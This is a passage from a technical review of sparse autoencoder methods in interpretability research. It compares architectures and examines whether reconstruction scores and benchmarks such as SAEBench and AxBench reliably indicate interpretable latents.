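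The experiments cover GPT-2 small, Pythia-160m and Gemma-2-2B. Across 51 released SAEs for Pythia, the rational version had lower reconstruction error in 47 cases, tied in three and did worse in one. The researchers also ran a good control, in which they repeated the fine-tuning with the activation's shape frozen. For three SAEs with 4,096 latents on Pythia, the reconstruction errors (multiplied by 100) were:

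| Original SAE | Original | Fine-tuned, shape frozen | Fine-tuned, shape trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.60 | 2.54 | 1.69 |
| JumpReLU | 1.34 | 1.33 | 1.31 |
| TopK | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.24 |

The gain is large over ReLU, the oldest of the three designs, but mostly small over the two newer ones. When training starts from ReLU, the curve develops a jump near zero, much like the one that JumpReLU's designers put in by hand in 2024. Even then, the improved ReLU SAEs closed only about 80 per cent of the gap to TopK at the two sparsity levels where the paper reports this comparison.

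The most striking figure, a 75 per cent reduction in error, should also be read with caution because it comes from a ReLU SAE with about 500 latents active on each token, for activations of only 768 numbers. Gao and colleagues had warned that reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active latents approaches the length of the activation. With about 40 latents active on each token, the reduction was 25 per cent.

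None of this answers a question about a language model. The paper does not describe what any latent responds to, and it contains no application. Its only check on the quality of the latents compares probes on eight classification tasks. Probes trained on the latents of one plain SAE averaged 93.69 per cent accuracy, and those trained on the latents of its rational version averaged 93.71 per cent. Yin and colleagues write that they "make no claim that the RSAE improves interpretability" and that their goal is reconstruction at fixed sparsity.

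They do show how much of a plain SAE's error comes from the shape of its activation. This is useful to anyone who wants accurate reconstructions, and upgrading an existing SAE takes little compute. The upgrade helps people understand a model only if better reconstruction does. Yin and colleagues leave combinations with Gated, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs to future work, so the next papers can follow the same template.

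### Two papers that claim more than reconstruction

Other recent variants target faults that affect findings more directly. Each latent in an SAE has two directions, one in the encoder that detects it and one in the decoder that writes it back. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) calls the inner product of the two the alignment score. A single latent can copy an activation perfectly only if its score is 1. In trained SAEs, many latents score near 1, but a substantial group scores near 0, and the paper conjectures that the low-scoring latents are artefacts of training.

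Their method forces every score to be 1. Training adjusts a free vector z for each latent, and the encoder direction is computed from z and the decoder direction d:

encoder direction = z + d · (1 − z·d) / ‖d‖²

Taking the inner product with d gives z·d + 1 − z·d, which is always 1.

Brzozowski and Chung report better reconstruction and two other benefits. In plain SAEs with 4,096 latents, the share of dead latents fell from about 20 per cent to nearly zero. SAEs trained from different random starts also learned more similar dictionaries. That similarity matters because a latent that disappears when someone repeats the training is poor evidence about the model.

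Brzozowski and Chung also used SAEBench's spurious correlation removal test. In one version, a classifier learns to predict professions from data in which profession and gender are correlated. Researchers delete the latents that seem to encode gender and check whether the classifier then does better on balanced data. Aligned SAEs did better than standard ones at every sparsity level on Pythia. On Gemma, standard SAEs did slightly better up to an L0 of about 110, and aligned SAEs did better above that. Brzozowski and Chung suggest that alignment helps more when an SAE has to be selective, but a higher L0 means a less selective SAE, so the Gemma result is evidence against this.

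Stępień and colleagues deliberately gave up some reconstruction accuracy. They argue that people who want to remove a concept from a model usually know which concept it is, so the SAE might as well learn it during training. Their ClasSAE works on image embeddings from CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and uses the 1,000 class labels of ImageNet. Each latent can be assigned to a limited number of classes. The training loss rewards both accurate reconstruction and having the latents active on an image assigned to that image's class. If 30 of 40 active latents are assigned to "Siamese cat", that class gets a score of 0.75, and the SAE predicts the class with the highest score.

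The standard version of ClasSAE explained 93.4 per cent of the variance in the embeddings, against 97.3 per cent for BatchTopK. When Stępień and colleagues shuffled the labels, explained variance rose to 97.7 per cent, so the lower figure comes from learning the classes. Their most accurate version classified 79.9 per cent of images correctly, against 76.0 per cent for a plain SAE with classes assigned to its latents after training, so the labels helped less with classification than one might expect. The editing results were stronger, as ClasSAE could suppress a chosen class with an average loss of at most 2.3 percentage points of accuracy on the others.

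This aim is more practical than a better frontier, although the tests are benchmarks and nobody outside the project had asked for these classes to be removed. Neither Stępień and colleagues nor Brzozowski and Chung set out to discover how a model works, but both papers show that researchers who propose variants don't always treat reconstruction as enough.

### Decomposing something other than activations

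A more ambitious kind of method changes what researchers decompose. A transcoder is built much like an SAE, but it learns to predict a layer's output from its input:

loss = ‖layer(x) − x̂‖² + sparsity penalty

A transcoder's latents describe what a layer computes, whereas an SAE's latents describe the activations at one point. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda introduced the method for language models in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) and used it to study how GPT-2 small handles sentences such as "The war lasted from 1732 to 17…", where the next number should be greater than 32. This was a methods paper that also reported a finding, but about a behaviour other researchers had already analysed. Anthropic later used a version that spans many layers to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches particular answers.

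A crosscoder uses one set of latents to reconstruct activations from several layers, or from two models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic presented it in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). If the two models are the same network before and after fine-tuning, latents that only one of them uses are candidates for what the fine-tuning changed. The paper includes an early comparison of this kind, so it contains a preliminary finding as well as a method.

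Parameter decomposition splits up a network's weights rather than its activations. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) looked for components that add up to the original weights and are each as simple as possible, only a few of which are needed for any given input. They tested the method on small artificial networks whose mechanisms they largely knew in advance. Such a test can show whether a method recovers the right parts, which is hard to check in a real language model, but researchers learn little new about the networks from it.

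## Does better reconstruction mean better understanding?

Most of the variants in the previous section reconstruct activations more accurately than earlier ones at the same L0. Their designers hope that a more accurate SAE will also have latents closer to the concepts the model uses. Since 2025, researchers have checked this by scoring SAEs on other tasks and by planting known features in artificial data. In these tests, large differences in reconstruction sometimes matter, but the small differences between recent variants poorly predict which SAE has better latents.

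### Why researchers compare reconstruction at fixed sparsity

There is a sensible argument for the standard comparison. If an SAE may use only 50 latents on a token, latents that point in the wrong directions should leave a large error, so a small error suggests that the SAE has found the directions the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) calls this an implicit premise of SAE evaluation. Accurate reconstruction is also valuable in itself, because the latents cannot explain anything that the reconstruction leaves out.

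The alternatives are less convenient because probing tests need labelled data and automated interpretability scores often fail to distinguish one architecture from another. Karvonen and colleagues think many researchers defaulted to measuring the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity, despite the measure's known limitations, because the other tests were narrow in scope.

*The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, identifies two assumptions behind the usual plot of reconstruction against sparsity (L0). The first is that the SAE with better reconstruction at a given L0 is the better SAE, and the second is that any reasonable L0 is equally valid, so the choice depends only on how much accuracy the researcher wants. Both assumptions are doubtful, but the plot remains in use. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026)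 still compares SAEs by how faithfully they reconstruct activations at L0s of 80 and 160.

Many papers measure fidelity by loss recovered, which the first section introduced. Its formula is:

loss recovered = (H₀ − H*) / (H₀ − H)

In the earlier example, the loss was 3.0 for the untouched model (H), 3.5 with the SAE's copy (H*) and 8.0 with the activation deleted (H₀), which gave a score of 90 per cent. Now suppose the SAE sits at a layer the model depends on more heavily, and deleting the activation raises the loss to 13.0. If the loss with the copy is still 3.5, the score rises to 95 per cent, even though the copy damages the model's predictions just as much as before. Almost any reasonable copy scores well because it is compared with deleting a whole layer's activation, which is so destructive.

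### How a better score can hide worse latents

Widening an SAE's dictionary at a fixed L0 is a step towards the hypothetical lookup-table SAE from the first section, which has unlimited latents and an L0 of 1. When Karvonen and colleagues widened their SAEs from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, loss recovered generally rose for every architecture. But most architectures became worse at keeping a concept within a few latents, probably because broad latents split into many narrow ones.

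Feature absorption, which Matryoshka SAEs aim to reduce, is a subtler problem. Suppose 100 tokens in a text refer to mammals, and 20 of those refer to pigs. The model represents an ordinary mammal as a direction m and a pig as m + p, where p stands for whatever is particular to pigs. An SAE can describe these tokens in two ways:

| | Separate latents | Absorbed latents |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens on which the "mammal" latent fires | 100 | 80 |
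| Tokens on which the pig latent fires | 20 | 20 |
| Direction of the pig latent | p | m + p |
| Total firings | 120 | 100 |
| Average L0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

The absorbed version looks better on the standard plot because it achieves the same reconstruction with a lower L0. If a researcher fixes L0 at 1.2 for both, the absorbed SAE can use its 20 spare firings to reduce error elsewhere. But its "mammal" latent fails to fire on a fifth of the mammals.

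Training can reach this state gradually. A plain SAE's sparsity penalty is the sum of its active latents' values. Suppose m and p have length 1 and lie at right angles. With separate latents, the penalty on a pig token is 1 + 1 = 2. It falls to about 1.62 if the mammal latent fires at half strength and the pig latent covers the rest, and to √2, or about 1.41, with full absorption. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) prove more generally in *A is for Absorption* that as absorption increases, reconstruction stays perfect and the sparsity loss keeps falling, provided the narrower concept sometimes occurs.

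The gaps are hard to notice because they follow no obvious rule. In an illustration by Karvonen and colleagues, the latent for words starting with S misses an arbitrary 5 per cent of them. The fraud department at the bank from the earlier sections might monitor a latent labelled "asks for money". If a separate latent for gift cards activates instead when an email asks for gift cards, the monitor will miss every such email, and the examples used to produce the label won't show the gap.

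The assumption that any reasonable L0 will do causes a related problem. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, show that when L0 is too low, an SAE mixes features that tend to occur together, because a mixture reconstructs better. For example, suppose there are two features, a and b, again of length 1 and at right angles. Half of the tokens contain both features and the rest contain only one, but the SAE can use only one latent per token. If its latents are a and b themselves, it reconstructs the single-feature tokens perfectly and the others with a squared error of 1, for an average of 0.5. If the latents are (2a + b)/√5 and (a + 2b)/√5, the error is 0.2 on every token. The mixed latents reconstruct better, although neither is a feature of the model. With an average L0 of 1.5, the latents a and b would reconstruct every token perfectly.

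Squared error also doesn't take into account what the missing part of an activation was used for. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that it measures how far the reconstruction is from the original, but does not directly measure whether a given property can still be predicted from the reconstruction. If a concept accounts for 1 per cent of the variance, an SAE can discard it and still explain up to 99 per cent.

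Something like this seems to have happened at Google DeepMind, where Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained linear probes to detect harmful requests. They reported in March 2025 that probes trained on an SAE's reconstructions did significantly worse on unfamiliar kinds of prompt than probes trained on the original activations. The SAE had apparently discarded information that the probes needed. A perfect reconstruction would have kept it, so reconstruction mattered, but one couldn't tell from the size of the error whether the missing information was important.

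### SAEBench: eight scores for the same SAEs

These examples show that better reconstruction can come with worse latents. To find out how often it does, Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs and scored them on eight metrics. The SAEs covered seven architectures: plain ReLU, the five main variants from the previous section, and p-annealing, which modifies the sparsity penalty. Each SAE had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and an L0 from 20 to 1,000, and was trained on activations from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B or the much smaller Pythia-160M.

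| Metric | What a good score indicates |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | The model predicts text well from the SAE's copy |
| Automated interpretability | A language model can predict from a latent's description which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | A classifier can detect a known concept from one to five latents |
| Feature absorption | The latents for a word's first letter have few unexplained gaps |
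| RAVEL | Changing some latents alters one fact about a city and leaves others alone |
| Unlearning | Suppressing some latents removes knowledge of biology and little else |
| Spurious correlation removal | Deleting a few latents rids a classifier of a misleading cue |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Deleting the latents for one class harms only that class's classifier |

In RAVEL, one of the practical tests, researchers encode the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE and copy selected latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". Ideally, the model then places Paris in Japan but still completes "People in Paris speak" with "French". An SAE that stores country and language in the same latents cannot pass, however accurate its reconstructions are.

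At L0s below 100 on Gemma, Matryoshka ranked fifth of seven architectures in loss recovered, behind BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and Gated, in that order, and ahead of p-annealing and ReLU. Yet it did best on five of the eight metrics, mostly at L0s between 40 and 200: feature absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. It led by 30 to 40 per cent on absorption and spurious correlation removal. It was also the only architecture that generally got better at separating concepts as the dictionary grew.

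Other SAEs besides Matryoshka also ranked differently on reconstruction and interpretability. P-annealing SAEs consistently beat Gated SAEs on absorption but did worse on loss recovered. Plain ReLU SAEs had the worst reconstruction but were the best at detecting a concept from a single latent when their L0 exceeded 200.

The frontier is still somewhat informative. ReLU had clearly the worst reconstruction, and it was also worse at much else, with other architectures outperforming it on five of the eight metrics. Karvonen and colleagues call a good frontier "necessary but not sufficient". Even "necessary" may be too strong, since Matryoshka did so well although its frontier ranked fifth, unless the word only means that an SAE should not fall far behind.

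Matryoshka's success has limits too. Above an L0 of 200 it was often no better than the others, and its advantage on spurious correlation removal did not appear on Pythia. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that this model is too small to represent concepts such as professions strongly enough for the test to work. A later audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, advises researchers not to use two of the metrics on which Matryoshka led, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. Matryoshka's results on absorption and RAVEL don't depend on those two metrics. Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda helped to develop both Matryoshka SAEs and SAEBench, so an independent replication would be useful.

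### Newer architectures on 113 classification tasks

If two years of work on SAE architectures has produced better latents, newer SAEs should make it easier to detect concepts that researchers can already label. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 datasets to test this and other uses of SAEs. Each dataset consists of texts labeled with the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another.

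For each dataset, they ran the model on the texts and passed its activation on the last token through an SAE. They then picked the latents whose average values differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a linear classifier on those latents alone. They scored the classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

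Kantamneni and colleagues compared architectures using Karvonen and colleagues' SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, which have 16,000 latents. The comparison covered eight designs, from the original ReLU SAE of October 2023 to Matryoshka in December 2024, with an updated ReLU version counted separately. They averaged each SAE's AUC over the datasets and took the best result across L0s for each architecture, because single L0s gave noisy results. With 16 latents per classifier, newer architectures did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant, and the improvement was considerably smaller than the variation in scores.

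This is weaker evidence against newer SAEs than it may seem. With only eight architectures, the correlation between release date and score would have to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, so the comparison could easily miss a modest real gain. Kantamneni and colleagues also saw signs of a slight improvement when they made the tasks harder, for example by reducing the training data. And release date is only a rough stand-in for reconstruction, since Matryoshka, the newest design, reconstructs less well than several older ones. But the result does rule out the large gain that readers of the variant papers might have expected.

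### Known features and random baselines

Korznikov and colleagues addressed the lack of ground truth by making artificial activations from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of SAE, giving each the correct number of latents and the correct L0, values that no researcher knows for a real model.

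In the simpler version, every feature was equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the features. Of the 3,200 true directions, only three had a close match among BatchTopK's latents (a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features, so the task was solvable.

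In the more realistic version, some features were active in about one activation in 16 and others in one in 300,000. All four SAEs reconstructed the activations about equally well, explaining about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the true features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent.

An SAE can reconstruct activations well from the wrong directions because so many combinations of directions are available. There are more than 10⁵¹ ways to pick 20 directions out of 3,200, and in a space of only 100 dimensions, many of these combinations land close to any given activation. Nearly all the features that the SAEs did find were common. Missing a feature that occurs once in 300,000 activations adds almost nothing to the average error. This is a problem for anyone who wants to find something rare, such as an unusual type of fraud.

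Features in this experiment occur independently of each other, unlike features in real text. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built larger artificial datasets with correlated and hierarchical features, and again found that SAEs with good reconstruction don't always have good latents. They regard such data as a minimum test, since an SAE that fails when the activations really are sums of directions is unlikely to work on a language model.

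Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. They reasoned that if the usual metrics detect real features, a trained SAE should easily beat one whose main parts are random. They made three such baselines:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions throughout training, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- The frozen encoder keeps its random encoder weights, so training can adjust when a latent fires only through its threshold.
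- The soft-frozen decoder may move its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

For BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, at an L0 of 160, the average scores over three training runs were:

| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
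| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on current metrics do not guarantee that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They think the probing scores partly reflect the size of the dictionary, because some of its tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance.

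Their summary that the baselines "match" trained SAEs slightly overstates the result, because it uses the best baseline for each metric and no single baseline comes close on all of them. The frozen decoder nearly matches the trained SAE at probing but falls well behind at editing. Across all models and layers with repeated runs, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

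The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction that training prefers. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a soft-frozen decoder can still learn a lot. The fully frozen baselines are therefore more informative.

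In this experiment, reconstruction distinguished trained SAEs from the baselines better than the other metrics did. It separated them in all 30 comparisons, and by a wide margin when the decoder or encoder was fully frozen. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the soft-frozen limit from 0.8 to 0.95, explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, while probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68. This could mean that reconstruction has little to do with useful latents, or that the probing and editing tests are too insensitive to detect the difference. The artificial data supports the first explanation, because the researchers could count the features in it directly.

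### Would an ideal SAE pass these tests?

A poor result on a task is evidence against an SAE only if a good SAE would have done well. Demian Till, one of SAEBench's authors, doubts that a good SAE would necessarily do well at probing. In a comment on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels's post about their paper, he imagines an SAE that finds every feature a model represents at a layer, each with a clear meaning and no reconstruction error. Such an SAE would be extremely valuable for understanding how the model works, but it might still do worse at probing than ordinary classifiers trained on the raw activations.

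One reason is that the contest uses the same layer for every task. If the model represents a concept clearly only at some other layer, even a perfect SAE at the chosen layer has no latent for it. The model may not even represent the concept as a direction at any layer. Till suggests that Gemma may not compute whether one sentence follows from another unless prompted to. An ordinary classifier can still do fairly well by combining many weak clues.

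A concept may also consist of many features. Suppose the bank wants to detect complaints, and its model has a separate feature for each of 40 equally common kinds, such as late cards and wrong fees. An ideal SAE would have one latent for each kind. A classifier limited to 16 of these latents would cover 40 per cent of the complaints, while one trained on the raw activation can use all 40 features.

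Till's argument mainly concerns comparisons between SAEs and other techniques, but it also weakens the comparison between SAE architectures. All the architectures used the same layer and the same limit on latents, so these restrictions did not favour any of them. But if the restrictions keep even a perfect SAE's score low, they leave little room for a better SAE to outscore a worse one. Kantamneni and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that even a model's true features might help only mildly with probing. They suggest further tests on models trained to play board games, where researchers know many of the features in advance.

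A commenter on the post accepted that the probing results matter little to someone who only wants to discover unknown features, but called them bad news for people who had hoped SAEs would be more broadly useful. The results would make sense if SAEs faithfully capture the model's own concepts, but these are not the concepts people want to detect. In that case, better reconstruction could improve understanding without improving any of the classifiers. Nobody has shown that it does, and this explanation would not account for Korznikov and colleagues' finding that SAEs missed features known to be present in artificial data.

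### Google DeepMind's retrospective

Google DeepMind's interpretability team believes that judging SAEs by reconstruction and sparsity slowed its work in 2024. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that the team was deprioritizing fundamental SAE research. They still considered it worthwhile but thought it should involve much less "hill-climbing on sparsity reconstruction trade-offs" and more work on specific faults. They cited Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging example, because a fairly small change to the loss had substantially reduced absorption.

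The team explained its regret in a December 2025 retrospective. It had taken up SAEs hoping they would give an interpretable description of any activation. Six months after Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, the team felt it had learned little about whether this was possible. It had found architectures with lower reconstruction error at a given sparsity, but could not tell what the lower error meant. Zero error would have been wonderful but seemed out of reach, and nobody knew how low the error had to be for SAEs to be useful for a particular purpose.

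This testimony deserves some weight because the team developed Gated and JumpReLU SAEs and is criticising the standard by which those designs succeeded. But the team is judging in hindsight, and nobody can test whether the work in 2024 would have gone faster with different metrics. The testimony is also not fully independent of the other evidence, since Nanda leads the team and co-wrote both SAEBench and the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues. Korznikov and colleagues' study comes from a separate group.

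The team says it learned far more from concrete tasks. For example, it had predicted that a classifier built on a few interpretable latents would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary classifier, but this was largely false. SAEs were more useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's internal signals for whether it can recall facts about a particular person.

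## Do benchmarks and leaderboards correct the problem?

Orgad and colleagues hope that shared benchmarks will help interpretability as they helped the rest of machine learning. Inventors of a new method could no longer choose only the comparisons that favour it, and readers could see how large the improvement was. Interpretability now has several such benchmarks, including SAEBench for SAEs, AxBench for methods of steering a model, and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour.

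*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, a May 2026 audit by SAEBench co-author David Chanin, explains why the reliability of such tests matters. Researchers improve SAEs through many small comparisons, and later work builds on whichever variant won. If the scores rank SAEs correctly, the small gains add up; otherwise, researchers build on variants that scored well by luck and abandon real improvements. A benchmark also gives researchers a new score to optimise, which they may be able to raise without learning anything about a model, as they could with reconstruction.

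### Two metrics that Chanin rejects

Chanin audited five of SAEBench's eight original metrics and a larger probing test added to the suite later. He advises researchers to stop using two of them, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). Both measure whether deleting a few latents removes one concept and leaves others alone, which sounds more useful than measuring reconstruction.

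SCR is the test that Brzozowski and Chung used, in which researchers try to stop a profession classifier from relying on gender. They delete the N latents whose average values differ most between men and women, and test the classifier on data where gender and profession are unrelated:

SCR = (accuracy after deletion − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

If the biased classifier gets 60 per cent right, deletion raises this to 69 per cent, and a classifier trained on balanced data gets 90 per cent, the score is 9/30, or 0.3.

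For TPP, researchers train a classifier for each of four professions. They then set to zero the N latents whose removal most damages one classifier, such as the one for nurses. The score is that classifier's drop in accuracy minus the average drop for the other three. If the nurse classifier drops 15 percentage points and the others drop 4 on average, the score is 0.11. The final score is the average over the four professions.

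In both tests N can be anything from 2 to 500, and the standard choice is 10.

### How much do scores change by chance?

In his simplest test, Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection, changing only the random seed, so any difference between the scores was noise. From the spread of the scores, he calculated how far apart two SAEs must score, with one run each, for the difference to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Because he estimated the standard deviation from only five runs, this threshold is about 3.93 standard deviations.

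| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, leaving other facts intact | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Probing on 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

Suppose a paper reports that a new SAE variant has a TPP score of 0.124 at N = 50, against 0.094 for the old design. The abstract could present the gain of 0.03 as a 32 per cent improvement, but the threshold is 0.083, nearly three times the gain. The difference between two runs on the same SAE has a standard deviation of 0.021 × √2, or about 0.03, so comparing an SAE with itself would produce a gap of 0.03 or more about one time in three.

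By Chanin's formula, averaging five runs per SAE lowers the threshold to about 0.031, so the imaginary authors would need six runs. (His text gives a threshold of about one standard deviation for five runs, but the formula gives about 1.5 standard deviations.) Averaging would address only the noise in the evaluation. Retraining the same design from another random start also changes the score, and the noise varied by up to a factor of two between the four SAEs that Chanin checked.

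A gain of 0.03 on the larger probing test would be far above its threshold of 0.008, so the noise comes from particular metrics. A reader who sees only a table of scores cannot tell which gains to believe.

### Do better SAEs get better scores?

A metric can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. To test for this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs, covering five architectures and seven levels of sparsity, on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. The activations came from the SynthSAEBench data that he and Garriga-Alonso had designed. Because the true features were known, he could measure directly how closely each SAE's latents matched them, then check whether SAEBench's metrics ranked the SAEs similarly.

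Probing did fairly well. The rank correlation between its scores and how well the SAEs matched the true features ranged from 0.48 to 0.87 on tasks involving features the SAEs had room to learn. (A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.) TPP's correlation was −0.03 at the standard N of 10. SCR's was 0.65 at N = 10 but −0.64 at N = 500, where better SAEs tended to score worse.

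Chanin also built an oracle SAE, whose latents were exactly the true features. SCR at its standard setting ranked the oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. SCR's correlation rose to 0.90 on one altered version of the artificial data and fell to −0.10 on another. Each of those figures comes from only five SAEs, so the exact values mean little, but researchers working on a real language model cannot know which version their model resembles.

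He then trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens of activations from Gemma-2-2B and evaluated them at intervals during training. TPP fell during training in all four SAEs whenever N was 50 or more. SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even at N = 10. Reconstruction, probing and automated interpretability all improved.

Chanin calls the decline a clear failure, since it would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. But the trends he reports leave out the first 100 million tokens, so they compare fully trained SAEs with briefly trained ones. A good metric could conceivably fall after that point, because feature absorption can get worse as training lowers the loss. This defence is hard to sustain for SCR and TPP, because both metrics also ranked SAEs badly on the artificial data, where the true features were known.

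### Telling similar variants apart

Most papers on SAE variants compare designs that differ in one detail. To imitate this, Chanin trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in how many shorter stretches of the dictionary had to reconstruct the activation at each training step. He trained each design from three random starts and calculated how much of the variation in each score came from the design rather than from the random start or the time of evaluation.

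Only seven of 34 metrics showed a clear difference between the designs, and another twelve showed weak evidence of one. Four of the seven measure reconstruction or the share of latents that are still alive. The other three were RAVEL's test of whether an edit leaves other facts intact and two versions of the larger probing test. For nine metrics, including both SCR and TPP at N = 10, a different design won with each random start. Chanin notes that this would happen fairly often by chance with four designs and three starts, but a researcher who trained each design only once would still have reported a winner.

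He also measured how well the metrics agreed. The average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44 on the four SAEs from the longer training runs, which differed in architecture or sparsity. It was 0.08 on the four similar ones, so a design's rank on one metric barely predicted its rank on the others. A researcher who runs the whole suite on a small modification will usually find some metric on which it wins.

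Reconstruction gives SAE researchers their most consistent scores. It ranked the four designs in the same order from every random start, but the previous section gave reasons not to trust it as a guide to the latents. On the most reliable probing score, which uses five latents, one design also came first every time, but it was not the design that came first on reconstruction. Researchers who just want a clean result therefore have a strong incentive to go back to the old reconstruction frontier.

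### What the larger probing test does better

In Chanin's audit, sae-probes was the most reliable metric apart from reconstruction. It is the version of SAEBench's probing test that uses the 113 classification datasets collected by Kantamneni and colleagues, while the original test used five. With so many more datasets, no single odd one can move the average much. Sae-probes also tunes each classifier by cross-validation, which means trying several settings on held-out parts of the training data. The spread between the scores of the four clearly different SAEs was five to seven times the fluctuation between one checkpoint and the next, compared with less than twice for automated interpretability.

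However, it tests only an SAE's encoder, which is a serious limitation. When Chanin shuffled a real SAE's decoder so that every latent had some other latent's direction, the score stayed at exactly 0.881. The shuffled SAE would be useless for editing a model, since a latent that detects Arabic script might now write back the direction for apostrophes. Its RAVEL score, by contrast, fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Its automated interpretability score, which also depends only on when latents fire, did not change.

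A high probing score is also less impressive than it looks because an SAE with random weights, adjusted to have the same L0 as the real one, still scored 0.745. Near the top of the scale, the test distinguishes poorly between SAEs. On the artificial data, nearly every trained SAE got more than 99 per cent of the simple questions right when the classifier could use 16 latents, although their latents matched the true features to quite different degrees.

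Chanin suggests that other metrics could adopt the larger collection of datasets and the careful tuning, which would make them steadier. A high score still would not amount to a discovery, because the 113 datasets consist of questions whose answers people already know. An SAE scores well if its latents match those labels, whether or not anyone finds out what the model does with the information.

### Do SAEs with clearer latents steer better?

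Researchers can also use benchmarks to study existing methods. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (ICLR 2026), Wang, Hu and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on three language models, with five architectures and six levels of sparsity. They measured each SAE's interpretability with SAEBench's automated score, and used AxBench to measure how well its latents could steer the model towards a chosen topic.

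The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a Kendall coefficient of 0.298. In roughly 65 per cent of pairs, the SAE with the higher interpretability score was also better for steering, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Wang and colleagues then kept only the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. Steering improved from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B, but its agreement with interpretability dropped to 0.08, indistinguishable from zero.

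The coefficient differs greatly between sparse and dense SAEs. Among the 15 SAEs with an L0 of about 50, it was 0.54 before selection, which means the two measures ranked about 77 per cent of pairs in the same order. Among those with an L0 of about 520 or 820, it was slightly negative. For people who use sparse SAEs, interpretability may therefore be a better guide than the average coefficient suggests, though 15 is a small group. Noise probably also makes the measured correlation smaller than the true one, since Chanin found that the automated score barely separates one SAE from another.

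Wang and colleagues answer a question about a whole class of methods, and ICLR accepted their paper. But they also propose a new way to select latents, and they claim in the abstract that it improves steering by 52.52 per cent over the best earlier criterion. Their average scores for the three models imply a gain of about 30 per cent, so they presumably averaged the gains in some other way to get the larger number. They also tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the group that steered best, which may inflate the result.

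### AxBench and the prompting baseline

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to what advocates of benchmarks hoped for. It compared interpretability methods for steering Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B against two techniques from outside the field, prompting and fine-tuning. The main result was that prompting the model to include a concept worked better than every existing method of changing its activations, and plain SAEs did badly.

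In the steering test, a model has to follow an ordinary instruction while bringing in an unrelated concept, such as baseball in a recipe for soup. Another language model rates the answer from 0 to 2 on three things: whether it includes the concept, whether it follows the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

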